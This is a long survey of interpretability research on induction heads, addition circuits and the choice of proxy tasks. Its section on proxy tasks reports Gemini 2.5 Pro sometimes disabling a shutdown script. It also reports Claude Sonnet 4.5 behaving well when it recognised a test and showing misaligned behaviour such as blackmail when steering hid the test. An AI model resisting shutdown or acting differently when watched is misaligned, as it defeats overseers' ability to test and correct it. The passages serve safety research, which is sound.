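### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens later in a text. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their score is equivalent to

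score = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.10 at position 50 and 0.15 at position 500, the losses are 2.30 and 1.90, and the score is the difference, 0.40. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" found a score of about this size once induction heads had formed, compared with less than 0.15 before.

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Copying alone can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt.

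Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the loss measure because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot learning on average, but one of their results suggests that it may not. After induction heads formed, a two-layer model scored about the same on this measure as a model with 13 billion parameters, although one would expect the larger model to be far better at learning tasks from examples. The researchers suggested that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out.

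### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified another group of heads that matter for few-shot learning. To score a head on the capitals task, researchers do the following:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Egypt:", so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
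3. Replace the head's output with the average from the correct prompts, and measure how much this helps the model give the right answer.

Heads that score highly on many tasks are called function-vector heads. The sum of their average outputs on a task is a function vector, which can make the model perform that task without useful examples. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

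### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They calculated both scores for every head and selected the top 2 per cent on each.

In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing induction heads could therefore harm performance because some of them also carry information about the task.

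To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind but kept any that were in the top 2 per cent for the other. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They then tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads, with ten examples in each prompt.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the loss measure |
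|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads in models with over 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models with over 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | A substantial drop, especially in larger models | The smaller effect in those models |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. The difference between them on the loss measure shrank as models grew.

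Without the control for overlap, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. This may explain why *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32 per cent on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with an effect that came from the heads with both properties.

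The comparison is not quite even, however. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes that the function-vector score selects heads by their causal effect on tasks with examples, not just by where they attend. Such heads are likely to matter for other tasks with examples too. The control also leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures, which might help through induction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that heads which only copy contribute little to few-shot learning more strongly than the claim that function vectors explain most of it.

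### How one kind may develop into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during training in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction.

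They propose two explanations. Induction heads may develop into function-vector heads because function-vector heads work better on tasks with examples. Or the same heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall as they take on the second. The first explanation doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second doesn't easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly lowers accuracy.

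A head can also keep contributing to induction after its induction score falls. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined heads that lost the induction pattern during training. Some had shifted to detecting repeated tokens, and the model still depended on them to continue repeated sequences.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads became prominent. Induction heads may therefore help with few-shot learning at first, or help function-vector heads develop. But this evidence is about timing, like much of the 2022 evidence for larger models, so something else could have caused both changes.

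### Training models to copy less, or more

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) tested the connection between copying and learning from examples in the prompt by changing the training. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair did not count towards the loss. This removed most of the reward for learning to copy. It excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens from the loss, a rough indication of how much ordinary text repeats itself.

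The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters this way and another the normal way. They tested both on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals, that require more than copying.

| | Normal training | Less reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that reached an induction score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

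The second model was 66 per cent less accurate than the first at continuing random sequences, but almost as good at few-shot tasks. It still developed function-vector heads, which still mattered for those tasks. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random hardly affected copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the drop in copying accuracy came from which tokens the researchers left out.

The last row of the table exaggerates the second model's advantage. In sentiment labelling, the normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent when the right answer no longer appeared in the examples. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", all five examples then have the same wrong label, and continuing with that label is reasonable. A model that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage here that has little to do with understanding the task.

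The study reduced copying without eliminating it, so a little induction might still help few-shot learning develop, but the sudden appearance of strong induction heads does not seem necessary. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further runs gave similar results.

The loss measure, by contrast, rose suddenly in the normal model and got worse during training in the other, although the two ended up with similar few-shot accuracy. Repetition in ordinary text can explain this. Suppose a third of later tokens are predictable by copying, and a model learns to lower its loss on those tokens by 1.2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Its average loss on later tokens falls by 0.4 nats, even if it has learned nothing else. When Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden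 rise disappeared.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead added repeated random sequences to the training data. In models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, this made induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. Removing the strongest induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones, especially in models trained only on natural text. As in the earlier studies, some of those heads may also have carried information about the task.

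### A richer task that copying can solve

Copying can also explain more than one might expect. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words in a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk through it. Each word in the prompt was a neighbour of the one before, but nothing in the prompt described the grid. After about 1,000 words, the model put about 90 per cent of its probability on valid next words. When the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the words formed a grid. They suggested that reorganising its representations to match the grid enabled the model to do the task.

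*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two are neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. The model can do the task by reusing earlier word pairs, without representing the grid.

Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero:

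| Heads removed | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Removing the induction heads left the grid visible in the plot, while removing the previous-token heads disrupted it. So the grid pattern alone was not enough for good performance.

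The pattern may be a side effect of the previous-token heads. These heads add information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for each word therefore contains a little of all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with random vectors e, adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

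This single step was enough to turn a shapeless cloud of points into a grid.

Lepori and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They found that models could continue such a walk immediately but struggled to use what they had learned from it later. The researchers describe the representations as largely inert.

The conference abstract of Arditi's post claims that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance on the task, which is more than this evidence shows. With the top 32 induction heads removed, the model still put about 0.40 of its probability on valid words, while spreading it evenly over all 16 words would put about 0.20 on them. Performance also continued to improve as the walk got longer. Weaker induction heads or another mechanism could explain this. Arditi acknowledges that the toy model simplifies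 what heads do and doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk.

The experiment supports part of the 2022 claim, because induction heads account for much of the model's performance on a task that seemed to require a map. But it doesn't restore the whole claim, because any pair retrieved from the prompt gives a valid answer on this task, whereas retrieving pairs from the prompt would not be enough to answer that the capital of Egypt is Cairo.

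### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers still disagree, partly about what counts as induction. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the model has to notice that each answer is one too high and reply "7". It found a mechanism similar to induction, except that the heads pass on the operation "add one" instead of copying a token. The study links them to function-vector heads.

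If induction includes passing on an operation, it may explain a good part of few-shot learning. This broader definition is close to the looser pattern completion that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. But they also argued that the heads that copy random sequences also do this more abstract work. Yin and Steinhardt's results are evidence against this for most such heads in the larger models they tested.

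*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) follows earlier work in dividing few-shot learning into recognising the possible answers and learning which answer goes with which input. In the sentiment task, copying from the examples can help a model recognise the possible answers by making "positive" and "negative" more likely, but it doesn't determine which label fits a new sentence.

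Function vectors are also only part of the explanation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) added a function vector for a simple pattern rule to prompts without examples, raising Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. When the researchers also removed nine heads that retrieve the answer, accuracy was only 13 per cent. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some of the candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models make the right answer less likely, and that removing them improved accuracy.

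Researchers agreed that induction heads exist and copy text, but disputed how much of in-context learning they explain. They explain a large part of it if the term means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, since so much ordinary text is repetition, but much less if it means learning a new task from examples. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two meanings and stated which one they had measured, so later researchers could test where the claim held.

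## Addition in small trained networks and in large language models

A correct explanation of how one model does a task may not apply to other models, because training can produce different methods that give the same answers. Addition is a good task for checking this because researchers have studied it both in tiny networks trained only to add and in language models with billions of parameters, and they can test a model on every problem within a given range.

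### Adding angles on a clock face

The best understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, the network could add the remaining pairs almost perfectly.

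It does this by turning numbers into angles. Modulo 12, each step is worth 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

10 → (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87)

5 → (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle. With x = 300° and y = 150°,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0

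sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which stands for 3. The network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(90° − 30°c). The score is 1 for 3, 0.87 for its neighbours 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, which is opposite 3 on the clock.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, and modulo 113 the gap would shrink to about 0.0015. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. For example, a second clock face could have steps of 150° instead of 30°. On that face 2 and 4 score −0.87, so their total over both faces is 0, while 3 has a total of 2. The next-highest totals now belong to 1 and 5, which have 1 each.

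Nanda and colleagues' main network used five such circles, and their explanation of it is unusually complete. Scores built from those five circles alone explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the circles' five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

The "grokking" in the paper's title is a sudden improvement on new problems long after a network has memorised its training data. Here it came after about 10,000 passes through the data, but the circles had been forming gradually before that. Accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers.

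### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to a network can produce a different algorithm. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, and both represented the numbers as points on circles. An ordinary one-layer transformer added the angles of the two points, which the researchers call the clock algorithm. The other network, in which they forced the attention to be the same for every token, learned to average the two points instead.

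In the modulo 12 example, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is in the direction 225° from the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 modulo 12 is also on this line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, a bit like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This requires absolute values, which an MLP block can easily compute, but doesn't require multiplying the two inputs together.

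The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of a candidate c show the difference between the algorithms:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle of one step. For the right answer, the clock score is always 1, but the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.97 for 1 + 2 and 0.26 for 10 + 5, even though both sums are 3.

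When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, so a formula can fit quite well even when it describes the wrong algorithm. Accuracy rose from 32.8 per cent with one circle to 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

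The researchers then trained many networks with varying amounts of ordinary attention. The networks tended to use the pizza algorithm when they had little of it and the clock when they had more, and wider networks needed more attention to use the clock. Some seemed to use a mixture. But only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had number representations that passed the researchers' test for circles. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have used circles in part, but others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The textbook example of modular addition might look quite different if a researcher had happened to study one of those.

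### Shuffles and other groups

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks in which one combines two operations and names the single operation that gives the same result. For example, shuffling five cards in one fixed way and then in another has the same effect as one of the 120 possible single shuffles. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that small networks can combine the operations of a group by turning them into matrices and multiplying those. To score a candidate c, the network compares it with the product:

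score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for operation a, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the rotations of a clock face, the formula gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock algorithm's score.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. For card shuffles, the simplest assigns +1 to shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. It rules out only half the candidates, so a network also needs a more detailed representation, such as one with 4×4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random starting points for each. Every network used the matrix method. But the 50 networks they trained on the same card shuffles differed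 in which representations they learned and in how many.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, the hypothesis that similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the hypothesis that they follow the same general principles but the details are partly arbitrary. The results support only the weak version, and the researchers conclude that studying a single network is not enough to understand how others behave.

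Chughtai and colleagues' finding that every network used one method seems to conflict with the discovery of the pizza algorithm. Half of their networks were MLPs without attention, much like the network in which Zhong and colleagues found the pizza. But the clock and the pizza both produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle, the kind of quantity Chughtai and colleagues looked for, so their tests may not distinguish the two. Whether two networks add in the same way can therefore depend on how detailed the description of their method is.

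*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) helps explain the variation. It finds that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases line up, so a different random start leads to different circles. The general pattern also appears in small models trained on broader tasks. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), models that learned modular arithmetic in several artificial languages used five frequencies for each language and task. *Assign and Add* (2026) also found periodic neurons in a model for which addition was only part of the task.

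Researchers can also mistake one algorithm for two. Earlier work suggested that networks use a less orderly method for modular multiplication than for addition, because representing the numbers seemed to require nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer can turn the multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 2 × 4 is divided by 7. When the researchers analysed the numbers in order of their exponents, a few clean frequencies appeared.

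### Ordinary addition in language models

The last digit of an ordinary sum wraps around, even though the sum itself does not. For example, 36 + 59 ends in 5 because 6 + 9 = 5 modulo 10. A language model might therefore use something like a clock for the last digit, but it also has to get the size of the answer right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do use a version of the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. The researchers described the representation of a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods T:

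helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each circle gives a number's remainder after division by that circle's period. For 36, the remainders are 0, 1, 6 and 36, and the 6, from the circle with period 10, is the last digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they patched the fitted helix into the residual stream at the first number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, or 86 per cent of the 8.34 increase from patching in the real activations. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, where it had 66 per cent of the effect of the real activations.

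In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers also modelled about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons as periodic functions of the two numbers and their sum. Patching in these approximations gave roughly 75 per cent of the performance of patching in the same neurons' real values.

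This is good evidence that GPT-J uses periodic representations, but weaker evidence that it adds angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model would apply the trigonometric identities. A model that represents every number as a helix will probably represent the answer that way too, whatever method it used to compute the answer. The pizza algorithm would also turn circular inputs into a circular output. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use together.

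### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, after examining GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They believe that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than by using a single algorithm. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even or the result has a particular remainder. Each rule raises the logit of the right answer a little, and together they make it the highest.

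In Llama 3 8B, the researchers found a circuit that reproduced 96 per cent of the model's performance on the four basic operations. Good results required only about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers. For each operation, the researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron matched a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covered, so many neurons may follow their rules only loosely. The 96 per cent figure measures the circuit's performance, not how well the rules describe the circuit.

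Removing neurons is a better test. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. They could also identify the neurons that mattered for a particular problem, such as 226 − 68, using only the rules that it satisfied. Removing those neurons did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

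About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation, so even a full list of the rules for addition would leave out much of how the model subtracts or multiplies.

### Where the accounts overlap

The two studies examined two of the same models and closely related versions of a third, so their disagreement is mostly about interpretation. Their descriptions are also more similar than they sound. For example, if three waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 each have a peak of 1 at the number 5, their sum is 3 for every number that ends in 5 and at most 0.5 for every other whole number. A neuron that adds these waves and filters out low values would follow the rule "the answer ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe this neuron as periodic, and Nikankin and colleagues could count it as a heuristic.

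Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part, but consider them only a partial view of the mechanism. It remains in dispute whether the neurons together carry out a rotation or act as separate rules, and neither study rules out a mixture. A rotation would be one procedure that covers every pair of numbers. With separate rules, the model could handle some pairs well and others badly, depending on how strong its rules for each pair are.

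For a third account, of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic presented its 2025 research as studies of simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", and addition was one of the tasks. The researchers trained a second network, in which most features are inactive at any one time, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. They then traced which features activated which others.

They found that the model computes the approximate size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is somewhere in the nineties. Another contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates features for answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a lookup table, and the model also uses them in contexts other than written sums.

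This supports the idea that the model combines simple rules, but they are more organised than a "bag" of rules. Rules about the inputs feed into rules about the output, which feed into more precise ones. This way of finding the last digit also differs from adding angles. But the network that imitates the MLP blocks could reach the same results as them in a different way. The researchers also tested their account only fairly coarsely, by strengthening or suppressing groups of features and checking whether the effects went in the expected direction.

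| Study | Models | Proposed method | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rotation of helices | Modelled neurons give about 75% of the performance of the real ones in GPT-J |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Many separate rules | The circuit gives 96% of the full performance in Llama 3 8B; 91% of its top neurons match a rule |
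| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Parallel paths for size and last digit | Changing features usually has the expected effect |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared. None is the share of sums that a model solves by the proposed method.

Addition also shows how easily researchers can misread a feature. When the Anthropic researchers looked only at examples from ordinary text, they mistook the feature for 6 + 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They corrected this by checking the feature on every pair of numbers. For most other tasks, including questions about tables, researchers can't check every possible input.

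### What carried over from the small networks

After finding that networks trained only on modular addition represent numbers periodically, as points on circles, researchers looked for the same circles in language models and found that they affect the answers. There is much less support for the idea that a network adds with one clean algorithm. Even the small networks had several, and no one has yet shown that a large language model adds by rotation alone.

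*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) strengthens the case for periodic features but also shows a limit of small networks as a guide to large models. Probes trained on addition in a Llama model could also steer the model on tasks about cycles, such as the months of the year, so the model seems to use the same features for both kinds of task.

The model's features had periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers, whereas a network trained on addition modulo 12 would place the months on a circle of 12. On this account, to find the month five months after October, the model adds 10 and 5 to get 15, then needs another step to reach March. A network trained only on modular addition solves a very similar problem, but it doesn't need to learn ordinary addition first. The study doesn't settle how the model adds 10 and 5, because steering a number's representation would affect the answer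 whether the model rotates angles or looks up digits.

### Whether mechanisms persist in larger models

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has roughly 230,000 parameters, judging by its dimensions. GPT-J has 6 billion, about 26,000 times as many. Most detailed work on arithmetic in language models concerns models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Frontier systems are almost certainly far larger, though their developers rarely publish their sizes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to commercial use than the others, but it was one of Anthropic's smaller models and is now two years old.

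There is some evidence that mechanisms persist as models grow. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing the neurons whose rules fit a problem did more damage than removing others in both the 8- and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. This suggests that the larger model relies on the same kind of rules, but it doesn't show that the two models have identical rules or combine them in the same way. The indirect-object circuit also reappeared in GPT-2 Medium, but one head played the opposite role.

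Models of similar size can differ too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, and suspect that Llama's different type of MLP block is responsible. All three models process a number such as 59 as one token, whereas Gemma 2 9B processes each digit separately and so must also combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not apply to models that process one digit at a time.

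Replicating a result in several models is therefore the strongest evidence about other models with the same kind of architecture and tokenizer. The five models in the table study all come from the Qwen and Llama families, so their agreement is weaker evidence about models built differently. Many frontier systems can also write out their working or run a program before they answer. Such a system could add two long numbers digit by digit in its written reasoning. An account of how a model adds 36 and 59 in one pass might then explain only a small step in the calculation, or none of it if the system uses a calculator.

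## Other ways to choose tasks, and how to test a proxy

Zhang and colleagues studied one small task, locating a table cell, and drew conclusions from it about table understanding. Researchers can also pick a task because solving it would be useful, study a series of increasingly hard tasks, share a standard set of tasks, or start from a single prompt. Each approach avoids some weakness of using a single atomic task but has its own drawbacks.

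### Choosing a task by its usefulness

In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures its progress on what it calls proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal, usually one about the safety of future models that nobody can study yet.

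Unlike cell location, which is a proxy for a capability, such a task is a proxy for a goal. It is a good proxy if succeeding at it would give researchers good reason to think they were closer to that goal.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The goal is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

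The team changed course partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had tried to make their reconstructions of a model's activations more accurate, without knowing how accurate a useful reconstruction had to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's new approach, Nanda (2025) says he learned little from this in the first half of 2024. The team learned more by testing what the autoencoders could do. They were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

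The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

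By this standard, the table study needs a goal, such as catching an assistant that takes a figure from the wrong column of a company's accounts. A suitable proxy task might be to use the model's internal column count to predict which of its answers are wrong. The prediction would have to beat a simple alternative, such as asking the model to check its answer. Even a correct explanation of how the model counts columns could fail this test.

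### When the task stops tracking the goal

A proxy task can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could mislead them and to try it on different data, but gives no rule for how often to check or how large a mismatch should make them drop the task. Researchers can't directly compare results on the task with the goal, because the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

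A partial remedy is to keep a second measure that nobody optimises. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Researchers who counted only those mentions would have judged all of these vectors successful. Choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would also be a mistake, because it might cause misbehaviour rather than reveal what the model would do anyway. It is safer to choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and to use the rate of misbehaviour only as a check. Researchers can also repeat the task on each new model and decide beforehand which result would make them abandon the task, though this could still reveal a problem too late.

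Another objection is that researchers will pursue better metrics instead of understanding. Research on a model's internals is slow and expensive, but on a proxy task it competes with methods that ignore the internals. If researchers continue only the work that scores best, they may drop correct explanations that have no immediate use. The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. In another test, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it.

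This answers much of the objection, as long as researchers judge explanations by such predictions and make comparisons with simpler methods only to test claims about methods. The team makes roughly this distinction, but it also thinks that most insights into current models matter mainly as evidence about which methods work. It would therefore see little value in an explanation of cell location for its own sake.

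A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that this may be true and thinks some researchers should work that way, but that too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task to check the result.

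### A ladder of database queries

A series of tasks that adds one difficulty at a time can show where an explanation stops working. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) presents such a series for database queries. The model reads a request in English and a description of a table, then writes the query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

| Level | What it adds | Example of a request |
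|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selecting columns | List the employees' salaries |
| 2 | Sorting | List them from highest to lowest |
| 3 | Counting, averaging and grouping | Count the employees in each department |
| 4 | Filtering | List only the entries that contain a "z" |
| 5 | Joining tables | Combine two tables that share a user number |

The wording of the request varies separately. The basic version uses the same names as the table. A second may use synonyms, such as "earnings" for a column called "salary". A third has more natural phrasing but exists only for the first level.

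The different wordings proved useful at the first level. The smallest model, with two layers and 33 million parameters, took the table's name from the description but copied the column names from the request. This shortcut works only if the request and the description use the same column names, so the researchers used the versions with synonyms for most of their later analysis. If they had studied only the basic version, they could have mistaken the shortcut for a general way of finding columns.

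They then looked for the attention heads that the small model needed at each level, and set the output of the others to zero. These are the results for the version they had trained on third-level queries with synonyms:

| Level of the queries | Heads kept, out of 32 | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 97.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 18 | 78.3% |

The published lists for all three levels share 13 heads, while random sets of the same sizes would share about six. This suggests that the harder queries reuse much of what the model needs for the easier ones. But each list includes at least half of the model's heads, so some of the shared heads may be useful for many tasks rather than specific to these queries.

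The models needed special training for this series because, before it, the smallest wrote only 2 per cent of the queries correctly and the two larger ones 24 per cent. The results therefore describe models specialised in SQL, unlike the general-purpose Qwen3-4B in the table study.

The search for heads also worked poorly in the larger models, where the selected heads recovered only 5 to 10 per cent of accuracy. The researchers had to keep whole layers instead. In a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, they needed 14 of the 24 layers to recover 71.6 per cent. They did not run this search on the fourth and fifth levels because it took too much computation and the returns were diminishing. As a result, the levels closest to real database work have the least causal evidence.

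### Shared benchmarks

If every team uses its own task and its own measure of success, it is hard to tell whether a new method is better or merely had an easier test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore created a benchmark with fixed prompts and a fixed altered version of each prompt for patching. It has four main tasks:

- identifying indirect objects
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
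- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states
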